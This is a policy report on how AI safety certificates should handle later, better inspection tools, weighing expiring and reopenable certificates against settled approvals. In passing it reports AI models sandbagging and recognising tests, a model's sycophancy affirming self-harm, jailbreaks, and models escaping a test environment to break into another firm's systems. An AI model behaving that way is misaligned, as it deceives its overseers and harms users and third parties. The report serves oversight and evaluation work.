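# Certifying AI models when later inspection tools may overturn the verdict

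## Why a safety verdict on an AI model may not last

A safety verdict on an AI model is a finding by a regulator, a court, an auditor or the model's developer that the model is or is not safe enough for a stated use. A certificate is a formal verdict that permits or supports the model's deployment. Any verdict depends on the inspection tools available at the time, and tools for inspecting AI are immature and changing quickly. A better tool may later reveal a serious flaw in a model that passed, even if the model has not changed. No one has settled what a regulator, court or developer should then do about the old verdict.

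### What there is to inspect

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. A general-purpose model has billions or trillions of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. An inspector can't read these weights line by line like the instructions of an ordinary program, because the information behind any one behaviour is spread across many units, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

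An AI model consists of its weights and the code that runs them. Most people use a model through a larger system. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A safety verdict can apply to a model or to a system.

Most deployed models are frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, fixes the weights, evaluates the model and deploys it, and the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. A stored copy of the weights therefore does not change, and a later inspector can test exactly the model that an earlier one passed. Some developers also publish their weights. Anyone can download, alter and run such an open-weight model, and the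 developer cannot recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends a risk analysis before development begins, covering the design and training choices that nobody can revise after release.

### Who gives the verdict

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, where developers apply their own thresholds unevenly. Government review in the United States is voluntary. A presidential order created a 30-day review window for new models but, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gave the government no authority to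 approve or block a launch. In December 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. That pledge is also voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

So the verdict that counts is often the developer's own decision to release the model. Ziosi and colleagues say the developer should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, then test the model and compare the results with those criteria. If the risk is too high, the developer should add safeguards and test again, releasing the model once the risk is acceptable. Some developers write up part of the reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers devised safety cases for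 mature technologies, and a safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of.

An outside audit adds some confidence, though less than the word "audit" may suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

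### The main inspection tools

Behavioural tests look at what a model does. A benchmark scores every model on the same tasks, while a red team adapts its attacks to the model it is testing. Both are black-box methods, because testers need only the model's inputs and outputs. These tests can miss failures that testers don't think to look for. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and a tester who had not thought of doing so would have passed that model. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence of how much comes to light after deployment.

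Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability. The usual means, according to a developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), are careful prompting, further training, and tools that let the model act as an agent. Without elicitation, a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than a later user will. Experiments have also produced sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability when tested, and some recent models show evaluation awareness, meaning they internally recognise that they are being tested. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence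 of alignment, meaning whether the model would behave as intended.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to explain its behaviour. It is a white-box method, and most techniques need the weights, which the developers of the strongest models usually keep private. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) explains its appeal by noting that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain them. The Oxford Martin post compares behavioural testing to a driving test, in which an examiner watches the car for an hour, and interpretability to checking that the brakes are connected to the wheels. Current interpretability methods are less reliable than this comparison suggests. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did, and Casper,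 Mindermann and colleagues find it unclear how far newer techniques beat simple alternatives. Interpretability findings are also harder to demonstrate. A red team that finds a flaw can usually produce a transcript of the model misbehaving, whereas a researcher who finds a suspicious pattern of internal activity has to infer the behaviour from it, and the inference can be wrong.

Extraction instead shows what a model contains, by recovering training text or personal data from it. A tester might supply the opening of a book and see whether the model continues it word for word. The results matter mostly to courts, in disputes over copyright and privacy.

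### Four reasons a verdict fails

The model may have changed since it was tested. Developers release updates, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A model that kept learning from its users would be even harder to certify. The Oxford Martin post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses less and less because most users who push back turn out to have legitimate reasons. Eventually, the original test results no longer apply to it.

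The way a model is used may change even if its weights stay the same. If a chatbot gains a memory, a web browser and permission to run code, an old test of its answers reveals little about its actions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and as users change their habits. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

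A safety verdict may also change because the standard does. Some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks, either because their models had crossed the old risk thresholds or because new regulations were taking effect. Such revisions can make an acceptable model unacceptable, or the reverse, even if no one has learned anything new about it.

This report concerns the remaining reason, which is that inspection tools can improve while the model, its use and the standard stay the same. The Oxford Martin post holds that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update. The model does stay the same until then, but the verdict is right only if the evaluators missed nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The flaw was already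 present when the model passed, and it was exposed through use, though a better test might have found it earlier.

It can be unclear whether a new elicitation technique changes how a model is inspected or how it is used. For example, someone might discover a prompting technique that makes a two-year-old model far better at breaking into computers. A workable rule is to ask whether the original testers could have applied the technique to the same weights if they had known about it. If so, they missed an ability that the model already had, and the case belongs here as one of better inspection. If the new ability depends on equipment that did not exist at the time, the use has changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin both for weak elicitation in the original tests and for later gains in capability. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers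 often leave the margin out.

### How often a pass is wrong, and how often a reversal is

Safety tests are more prone to false negatives (passing a flawed model) than to false positives (raising an alarm about a sound one), because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

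Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, and that today's tool finds half of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. Some years later a better tool arrives, and a regulator runs it on every model that passed. It finds 90% of the flaws that the old tool missed, but it also raises a false alarm on 2% of sound models. For 1,000 models the counts are these:

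| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Today's tool rejects | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Today's tool passes | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Later tool flags, among those passed | 45 | 18 | 63 |
| Later tool passes as well | 5 | 882 | 887 |

A model that passes today still has a 5.3% chance of being flawed (50 out of 950). In general, if *p* is the share of models with a flaw, *s* is the share of flaws that the tool finds, and the tool gives no false alarms, this chance is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]. The later tool flags 63 of the 950 passed models (6.6%), and 18 of those flags (about 29%) are false.

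New inspection tools will therefore overturn some passes, even if every tester did honest and competent work. A regulator who treats each reversal as a scandal has misunderstood what a pass meant. But some reversals will be wrong. Withdrawing all 63 certificates at once would take them from 18 sound models, while ignoring the new tool would leave 45 flawed models in use.

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how rare the flaw is. If only 1% of models are flawed and everything else stays the same, about four flags in five are false, because there are many more sound models to flag by mistake. If evaluators then run a second tool on the original 63 flagged models, and it has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent of the first tool's, fewer than 1% of the models that both tools flag will be sound. Such independence is hard to achieve, though. Two tools that rely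 on the same internal signal will tend to be wrong about the same models, and a model that recognises tests may get past both. No one knows the tools' real error rates on deployed models either. Researchers estimate them in experiments where one team plants a flaw and another looks for it, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Five answers

There are five proposed responses to this problem, and a regulator could combine several of them. The first is to give every certificate an expiry date and reopen it sooner if new evidence emerges, including evidence from a better tool. The second is to let an approval stand for as long as the model and its use stay the same, so that developers and their customers can rely on it. Third, where nobody can undo a release, as with open weights, some would wait until the tools are good enough. The fourth is to have developers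 keep weights, logs and test records, whatever the verdict, so that later inspectors can examine them. The fifth is to allow the release and make the developer pay for harm from flaws discovered later.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts. If better tools seldom change the finding on an unchanged model, expiry dates burden everyone and catch very little. If they often do, letting approvals stand protects many flawed models. The share of reversals that are mistaken matters just as much, because it determines how much harm reopening verdicts does. The case for waiting depends on how fast the tools are improving and how much harm a release can do before they catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof leave people exposed in the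 meantime. Keeping old weights is worthwhile only if they can still run years later and their keepers can protect them from theft. Liability requires a court to trace a harm to a particular flaw, and the same report finds it uncertain whether existing law can do this when a model's developer, the builder of an application, the company that deploys it and the user may each have contributed.

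## The case for certificates that expire and can be reopened

Suppose a regulator certifies a model in 2026, and in 2028 another company applies to deploy an exact copy of it for the same use. By then the regulator has a better inspection tool, finds a serious flaw and refuses the application. The first company's copy has the same flaw but stays in service because its certificate is still valid. It is no safer than the second copy, though the regulator may have other reasons to leave the certificate alone, chiefly that customers have built on the model.

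The case for provisional verdicts is that clean tests cannot prove a model harmless. A pass is only as reliable as the search behind it, and that search counts for less when a better tool arrives.

A flaw that certification missed can also do more damage in a model's second year of use than in its first month, because a popular model gains users and they give it more to do. Retesting is fairly easy. An evaluator can load a stored copy of the weights and run a new test without taking the model out of service.

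Rough numbers show when retesting pays. Take again the 950 models that passed today's tool in the earlier example, of which the later tool rightly flags 45 and wrongly flags 18. Let *H* be the harm that the regulator prevents by acting on a flawed model, *c* the cost of one retest, and *W* the loss when the regulator acts against a sound model. Retesting all 950 pays if

45*H* > 950*c* + 18*W*, or roughly *H* > 21*c* + 0.4*W*.

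If only 1% of models are flawed, the condition becomes *H* > 221*c* + 4.4*W*. At $100,000 per retest, testing adds about $2 million to the threshold in the first case and $22 million in the second, which is small compared with the damage from a major cyberattack. *W* varies far more. It may be the whole value of a product with millions of users if the regulator withdraws every flagged model, or a few weeks' inconvenience if the regulator responds with a temporary restriction and a second test. The case for reopening therefore depends more on what the regulator does after a flag than on the price of the test.

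Permanent certificates also reward haste, because a developer certified before better tools arrive keeps its certificate. But if certificates can be reopened, a developer that builds a better tool may avoid using it on older models, since it could lose a certificate by doing so. Certificates should therefore expire automatically, and people outside the company should have the right to request an earlier review.

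### Writing down what a verdict rests on

A regulator can't sensibly reopen a verdict unless someone has recorded the reasons for it. If the file says only "pass", nobody can tell whether a new finding undermines the verdict. The best available way to record those reasons is a safety case, a structured argument for a model's safety that some developers already write.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set the limit on acceptable risk. In the paper's sketch for a current model, that limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments are the reasons for believing the model stays under the limit, and the evidence supports them. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model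 and with what safeguards. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, presuming the system is unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise, and a board or regulator decides.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they spread to other industries after a series of accidents led engineers to doubt that following design rules was enough. A safety case has to make a claim about the outcome, so inspectors with better tools can later show that the claim was false. If an approval certifies only that the developer followed the rules, a later discovery that the system is unsafe doesn't contradict it. Buhl and colleagues give "the system was tested with SOTA [state-of-the-art] techniques" as an example of an inadequate claim, and it too would remain true if better tools later showed that the system was unsafe.

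Engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system leaves service. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the safety cases proposed for frontier AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment and for relying mainly on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with the model. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Their criticism also matters for certification, because a better inspection tool is most likely to overturn a case that rests on having found nothing. If the developer can also show that it kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data, a surprising test result is less likely to overturn the case.

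*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* proposes linking each claim in a safety case to the evidence for it. When a piece of evidence changes, the developer can follow the links to see which claims have lost their support, without rebuilding the whole case.

### A claim that a new tool defeats

An invented example shows how this works. A developer offers a model through its own servers and argues that the model does not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The safety case contains three claims:

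- **Inability.** The model cannot break into a defended company network without expert help. In tests it completed 8 of 200 practice intrusions (4%). The developer had set the limit at 20%, to leave a margin for weak elicitation.
- **Monitoring.** The developer's monitoring software catches at least 95% of attempted attacks. A red team established this with transcripts of the model's own attempts.
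- **Access.** Only customers whose identity the developer has checked can use the model. An auditor confirmed this from account records.

A year later, researchers publish a new elicitation method. They briefly train a copy of a model on ten solved intrusions, which is enough to stop some models from sandbagging. With this method, evaluators get the certified model to complete 62 of the 200 intrusions (31%). The original testers had the weights and could have done the same if they had known how, so this result comes from better inspection, not from a change in how the model is used.

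The regulator must first determine whether the extra training revealed an ability or taught one. Evaluators give the same ten examples to an older model that they believe lacks the skill, and its score rises only from 2% to 4%. This is good evidence that ten examples teach little, but it is not conclusive, because a stronger model may learn faster. Evaluators could also train the certified model on ten examples of an unrelated task. If its intrusion score still jumps, those examples cannot have taught it to break into networks.

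If it does, the original 4% remains an accurate record of the first test, but the inability claim is now false. The monitoring claim's 95% figure has also lost its support, though no one has shown it to be wrong, because the red team tested the monitor on clumsy attacks and competent ones may look different. The access claim is unaffected.

The regulator doesn't have to start again. It can bar the model from using network tools for a month while the developer reruns the monitoring test on transcripts of the stronger attacks. If the monitor still catches 95% of them, the developer can submit a new case that admits the model has the ability but relies on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to move in this direction anyway as models become more dangerous. If the monitor catches only 60%, the regulator has good grounds to suspend the certificate.

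### How long a certificate should last

The certificate should identify the exact weights, the system around them and the permitted use. It should also list each inspection tool, its version and the effort spent on elicitation. Without that list, a later reviewer cannot tell whether a supposedly new method adds anything to what the first testers did.

An expiry date ends a certificate even if nobody has raised an alarm. If the period is too short, evaluators waste time on models about which nobody has learned anything new. If it is too long, the developer may retire the model before the date arrives. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a cleverer deadline, based on gains from better prompting and supporting software. The developer allows for a year's expected gains and has to write a new safety case once the actual gains have used up the allowance. That might take four months if progress is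 fast and two years if it stalls. A regulator could also set a fixed time limit and end the certificate as soon as either the allowance or the time runs out.

Evaluators should then use current inspection tools, because repeating the original tests on the original weights would mostly confirm that the weights are the same.

### What should trigger a review, and who may ask

A validated new tool is one of three kinds of event that would justify reopening a certificate before it expires. "Validated" needs a definition, because researchers constantly announce new methods and many do not hold up. A tool could reasonably count as validated once its makers have tested it on models with known flaws and on models they have good reason to think sound, they have published both error rates, and another team has reproduced them. The second group is easy to neglect, but without it nobody can estimate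 how many certificates the tool would overturn by mistake.

Another trigger is an incident, meaning actual harm or a near miss. The last trigger is a finding about a sister model, one that shares a base model or much of its training data with the certified one. If one of them learned a dangerous behavior in training, the other may well have it too, and evaluators can run the same test on it with little extra work.

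The developer sees the most evidence about its model and should have a duty to report findings that could justify reopening the certificate. It also has the most to lose, so the regulator, accredited evaluators, companies that deploy the model and outside researchers need a right to request reopening too. Competitors would abuse an unrestricted right, so anyone making a request should have to supply a reproducible result and identify the claim in the safety case that it undermines.

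A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof when someone challenges a certificate before it expires. The challenger has to show that the inspection tool works and that its result bears on a claim the certificate relies on, and the developer then has to re-establish that claim by a deadline. If the burden always lay on the developer, a rumour could be enough to suspend a certificate, and if the regulator had to prove that a certified model is dangerous, the model could stay certified because nobody yet knew enough to do so. When the certificate expires, no challenge is needed, and the developer carries the whole burden, as it did at the original certification.

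The response should match the strength of the finding:

| Result of the review | Response |
|---|---|
| The new tool supports the old verdict | Keep the certificate and add the tool to its record |
| A claim has lost its evidence, but no one has shown it to be false | Keep the certificate for a short time, with extra monitoring and a deadline for new tests |
| Evaluators reproduce a flaw that affects some uses | Restrict those uses or require a tested safeguard |
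| Evaluators reproduce a serious flaw that no safeguard contains | Suspend the certificate, and withdraw it if the developer cannot correct the flaw |

These steps keep *W*, the harm from a false alarm, low while doubt remains. They work best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If the model is open-weight, a regulator can withdraw permission but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

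### What the law requires now

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act provides for certificates much like these. As adopted in 2024, it limits a certificate to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and to four years for AI in listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. A developer can renew the certificate after a reassessment. If the issuing body finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate in proportion to the problem, unless the developer fixes the problem by a set deadline. The developer can appeal.

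The scheme covers only high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. For most of the listed sensitive uses, the developer does the assessment itself and receives no certificate. General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which has no certificates. Under Article 44, a better inspection tool is not in itself a ground for review, although an assessor could use one at renewal. A certificate can also last four or five years, which is a very long time in a field where ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026.

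Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice. The code comes closest to requiring developers to re-examine old models with new tools. Signatories agree to update their report on a model's risks when something seriously weakens its reasoning, such as an incident with a similar model or a material improvement in evaluation methods. But this commitment is only to update the report, and the developer is the first to judge whether an improvement is material.

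American state law concentrates on the company's conduct. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking one. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. A developer could receive a clean audit every year while a model it approved long ago still had a flaw that newer tools would find.

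### What developers have promised

Developers' own frameworks provide for repeated testing. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared three of these frameworks. It found that they set the timing and frequency of evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Testing after deployment could catch an old mistake, but only if the evaluators use better methods. Developers also revise their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating the document as its processes and legal duties change. Such a revision applies to future decisions, and a model that passed under the old text can keep its pass.

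The wording makes these promises hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other industries, and the median score was 18%. Important commitments often came with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". If a company promises to re-evaluate its models "as appropriate", an outsider can hardly show that it has broken the promise. Internal auditors might notice, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them. These scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse.

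Safety cases are also still largely an ambition. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company wrote there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

A day later, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside audit and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump described the voluntary accord as morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

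The accord originally had no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced an end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors and forming the internal teams. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

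None of this obliges anyone to retest an old model. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the clause on auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that without asking whether a particular model should have passed. The December announcement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring model safety. A conscientious auditor might take that to include old verdicts, but the company would be free to disagree.

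### What auditors propose

Proposals for frontier AI auditing go further, though mostly in response to changes and incidents. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions fail. They would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Their examples of major events are new releases and serious incidents, not new inspection tools, but their scheme could easily cover those too. The auditor would state in the finding that it assumes no validated method gets a much higher score from the model. Once such a method appeared, the finding would lapse.

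Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work continuously inside the company, with access like that of employees, and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious incidents and material changes would prompt a targeted investigation. Evaluators already inside the company could try a new tool within days of its publication, rather than waiting for a certificate to expire.

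Commercial certification has moved in the same direction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint scheme that adds technical tests of AI agents to a conventional audit of a company's controls, and repeats the tests every quarter as risks evolve. Repeating the same tests would mainly catch changes in the product, so whether the scheme catches old mistakes depends on how often the certifier replaces the tests.

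### Whether review would become a formality

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Critics have long argued that safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are very difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Expiry dates could make rubber-stamping worse, because a reviewer with fifty renewals due by the end of the month will be tempted to change the dates and sign without a new review.

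The objection is serious, but a regulator can measure the problem. It could add a few models with planted flaws to the genuine renewals without telling reviewers which ones they are. Suppose reviewers examine ten such models and pass them all. If they normally caught half of such flaws, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand (½ to the power of ten is 1/1,024), so the regulator could safely conclude that they were catching far fewer. Without planted flaws, a long run of clean renewals may mean either that the models are sound or that nobody is checking them. Reviewers who do well on planted flaws may still miss natural ones, though.

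A second safeguard is to require each renewal to use at least one validated tool that the last review lacked. If no such tool exists, the regulator can extend the certificate without further tests.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, and retesting old models takes their time away from new and probably more capable ones. Desai also warns that expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers. A regulator could reasonably retest the most widely used and most capable models first and let certificates for minor ones run longer. This would leave some flaws in minor models undetected, but a stricter rule would probably miss more if there were too few evaluators to apply it properly.

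### Whether auditors could reverse a verdict

A diligent reviewer may still lack the means to overturn a verdict. Charnock and colleagues describe six days that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI in mid-2026, investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's systems. The investigators could not look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure or query the model involved, and an evaluator who can't query a model can't try a new tool on it. They also had too much material to read, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

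Better access is possible and produces results. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

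A certifier's lack of independence is a separate problem, and it is worse for a reversal than for a first verdict. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the report. OpenAI may have used its approval right only to protect confidential details. Still, if a developer must approve any announcement that its certified model is unsafe, the public may never hear of it.

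Apollo's terms are better on this point. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees have told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits on redaction. They also recommend that serious unresolved findings go to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body.

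Desai objects that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Under the accord, an auditor who helped design a company's controls could also declare that they work.

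Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, with power to revoke accreditation, and new payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

Even an independent auditor may hesitate to announce that its earlier verdict was wrong. The simplest remedy is for the regulator to assign the reopened case to a different auditor. The list of tools on the original certificate would then also protect the first auditor, because anyone could see whether it missed something its tools should have found or lacked the tool that later found the problem.

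## The case for approvals that stand

When a regulator withdraws a certificate, the model's customers can lose more than its developer does. Suppose a chain of clinics buys a certified model to sort patients' messages by urgency, connects it to its records, retrains its staff and closes the telephone line the model replaced. Three years later, a new inspection tool raises doubts about the model, and the regulator withdraws its certificate. The developer can offer a newer model the same day, but patients will have neither a model nor the telephone line until the clinics have tested the replacement, adapted their software and retrained their staff.

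Even the prospect of withdrawal can do harm. If regulators withdrew 10% of certificates each year, a model would have only a 59% chance of keeping its certificate for five years, so a cautious clinic might stay with older software that misses more emergencies. Governments do sometimes act suddenly. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made a leading AI company switch off two of its main models after signs that users might be able to jailbreak them (get around their safeguards). Such an order can affect businesses whose own use of the models was harmless.

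Endless review also invites abuse. If each inspection tool wrongly flags 2% of sound models, and the tools' errors are independent, a competitor who runs thirty of them on a sound model has a 45% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Defenders of finality accept that some settled decisions are wrong, but they argue that a decision anyone can reopen at any time is of little use to the people who have to act on it.

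### How the law protects settled decisions

American civil courts reopen final judgments only on narrow grounds. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) lists five specific reasons and a catchall for any other reason that justifies relief, according to Mann in *Justices reject relaxed “catchall” standard for reopening a final judgment*. One of the five is new evidence. Under the wording in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*, the party must have been unable to find it with reasonable diligence in time to ask for a new trial, which means within 28 days of the judgment. The party must also apply within a year. The U.S. Court of International Trade has the same limit in its nearly identical rule.

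The catchall has no fixed deadline, so anyone who finds evidence late would naturally turn to it. The U.S. Supreme Court kept it narrow in *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (June 2025), reversing a lower court that had applied a more relaxed test. A party must show "extraordinary circumstances" and must not be at fault for the delay. Later developments in the law rarely qualify as extraordinary.

Full approval of a medical device protects its maker in a different way, by limiting lawsuits. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996, two years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. His doctor had used it in a type of artery the label advised against and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the stated limit of eight. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, alleging defects in the catheter's design,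 labelling and manufacture. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the approval barred claims challenging the device's safety. Federal law forbids states to add to the federal safety requirements for such a device, and the Court treated a state's ordinary duties of care as added requirements.

Part of the reasoning was that the FDA is better placed than a jury to weigh a device's risks. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full application and compared the device's benefits with its dangers. It had approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived, because the alternatives were worse. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. An inspector who finds a flaw in an AI model can likewise overlook the model's benefits, since the original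 certifiers may have allowed for such flaws and judged the model worth having anyway.

But a device maker gets this protection only through full approval. Most new devices reach the market through a lighter review, in which the maker shows only that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The Court had already refused to give that review the same effect. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and fully approved 32. The voluntary audits that AI companies have agreed to are much closer to the lighter review. In *Certified Uncertain* (2026), written for the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, Depp opposes copying the device system at all and warns that an AI certificate could deprive injured people of a remedy.

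Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor runs for decades under its licence while engineers keep learning about its risks. "Backfitting" means changing an approved plant or its procedures because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under 10 CFR 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*, as of July 2026), the NRC must ordinarily show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that this gain justifies the cost at that plant. In its analysis, the NRC considers factors including lost operating time, workers' radiation exposure, demands on its own staff and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

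The NRC describes backfitting in its guidelines as an expected and inherent part of regulation, so the rule was never meant to keep old plants unchanged. In later guidance, the NRC says that formal review provides discipline and predictability and makes the best use of both sides' resources. Under the rule, the regulator bears the burden of proof, whereas an expiring certificate puts it on the developer. Reactors are subject to both arrangements, because operators must apply to renew their licences after at most 40 years. The NRC is now revising much of this system. According to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), a proposal of more than 550 pages could change or extend the terms of site permits, manufacturing licences and licence renewals.

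### Judging conduct within a bounded use

The clinics' model only ranks messages. If evaluators have tested it thoroughly on that task, a later discovery about its internal workings need not change the verdict.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) defend this way of judging AI. The fallacy is the belief that evidence about a model's internal mechanism should decide whether anyone may deploy it. They point out that medicine lets a surgeon operate without a theory of her mind, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and a procedure for withdrawing her licence. Amo Alonso and Pavone make a similar point about jet engines, which engineers learned to control by measuring and correcting a few important quantities, without a complete mathematical account of the engine. But this method works while the machine is running, so it supports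 constant supervision better than it supports a lasting verdict.

Konrad and colleagues would approve a model only for particular uses, because its ability can differ sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many kinds of work. But on one managerial task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. A model might therefore be good enough to sort patients' messages but not to diagnose the patients.

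Their proposed standard, Verification Coverage, has six components:

| Component | What an evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The share of real queries that fall within the approved use |
| Verifier strength | A reliable way of checking the outputs |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the deployment |
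| Contestability | A way for affected people to obtain reasons and appeal |
| Revocation readiness | Advance thresholds for restricting or withdrawing the deployment, and a named person to decide |

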